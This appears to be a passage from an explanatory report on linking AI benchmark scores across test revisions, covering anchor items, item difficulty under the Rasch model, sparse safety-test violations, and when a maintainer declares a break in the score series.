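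A subject that the general scale barely covers needs its own benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the company added 34 to build a separate cyber index. Epoch AI also scales the domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they cannot show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

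The second assumption is that each item is equally hard for old and new models of the same ability. Leaks violate this assumption, but so can ordinary changes in how models work. For example, being able to run code while answering makes long calculations much easier for a new model but helps less with proofs. An item-by-item comparison can detect such differences if it includes enough old and new models. With only one of each, the auditor can see that their patterns of right and wrong answers differ, but cannot tell whether the difference is typical of newer models.

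Anchors also need to be suitably difficult for the systems on both sides of the link. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that an item is most informative about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. In the Rasch model, the information from one item is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%. Twenty anchors that a system has a 95% chance of passing therefore give about as much information as four that it has a 50% chance of passing.

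Safety tests have this problem almost by design. If a chatbot breaks the rules on 2% of prompts, a typical prompt gives less than a tenth of the information of a well-matched one, and a set of 20 anchors would produce even one violation in fewer than half of all runs. The maintainer would need hundreds of ordinary anchors or fewer, much harder ones. AILuminate's planned rotation would make linking more difficult if it replaced the prompts hard enough to be useful anchors.

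The data alone cannot place a system that gets everything right or everything wrong. Moses points out that the usual maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist for such a test taker, because an even higher or lower ability would always fit better. Other methods still produce an estimate, but it depends partly on what the analyst assumed about abilities in advance. New benchmarks are also hard to place. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

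Links between private and public results can be weak for the same reason, a lack of common evidence. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a secondary summary, reports that Anthropic's internal version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with only sparse links to Epoch AI's public data. A score of 160 may therefore not mean the same thing on the internal and public versions.

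### When to declare a break in the series

A maintainer should end one series of scores and start another if any of these is true:

- The two releases have no usable anchors, because nobody can run the old systems and the shared items have leaked or changed.
- Anchor systems change places, or their scores shift by different amounts, and sampling error cannot explain it.
- The new release measures something different.
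- The anchors are so easy or so hard that nearly every system gets the same result on them.

If the maintainer changes the evaluator model, it can have the new evaluator grade the stored answers from the old release. If the new grades rank the answers in roughly the same order as the old ones, the maintainer can link the two sets of grades. If they don't, as with the Mistral evaluator that gave nearly every proposal the same grade, results that depend on the new evaluator need a new series, but results from automatic checks can continue in the old one.

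When the link between two versions fails, the maintainer should leave a gap in the chart and publish the new scores without a percentage change from the old ones. Whoever set the pass mark has to set a new one by deciding what level of performance is acceptable on the new version. Converting the old mark with the failed link would hide the fact that the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

The maintainer can make the next revision easier to link by archiving a few open-weight systems of different abilities, keeping some items secret for use as future anchors, and storing every system's answer to every item. Even secret anchors become less reliable with use, because providers can record them each time they appear in a test, so the maintainer should leave some unused until the revision.
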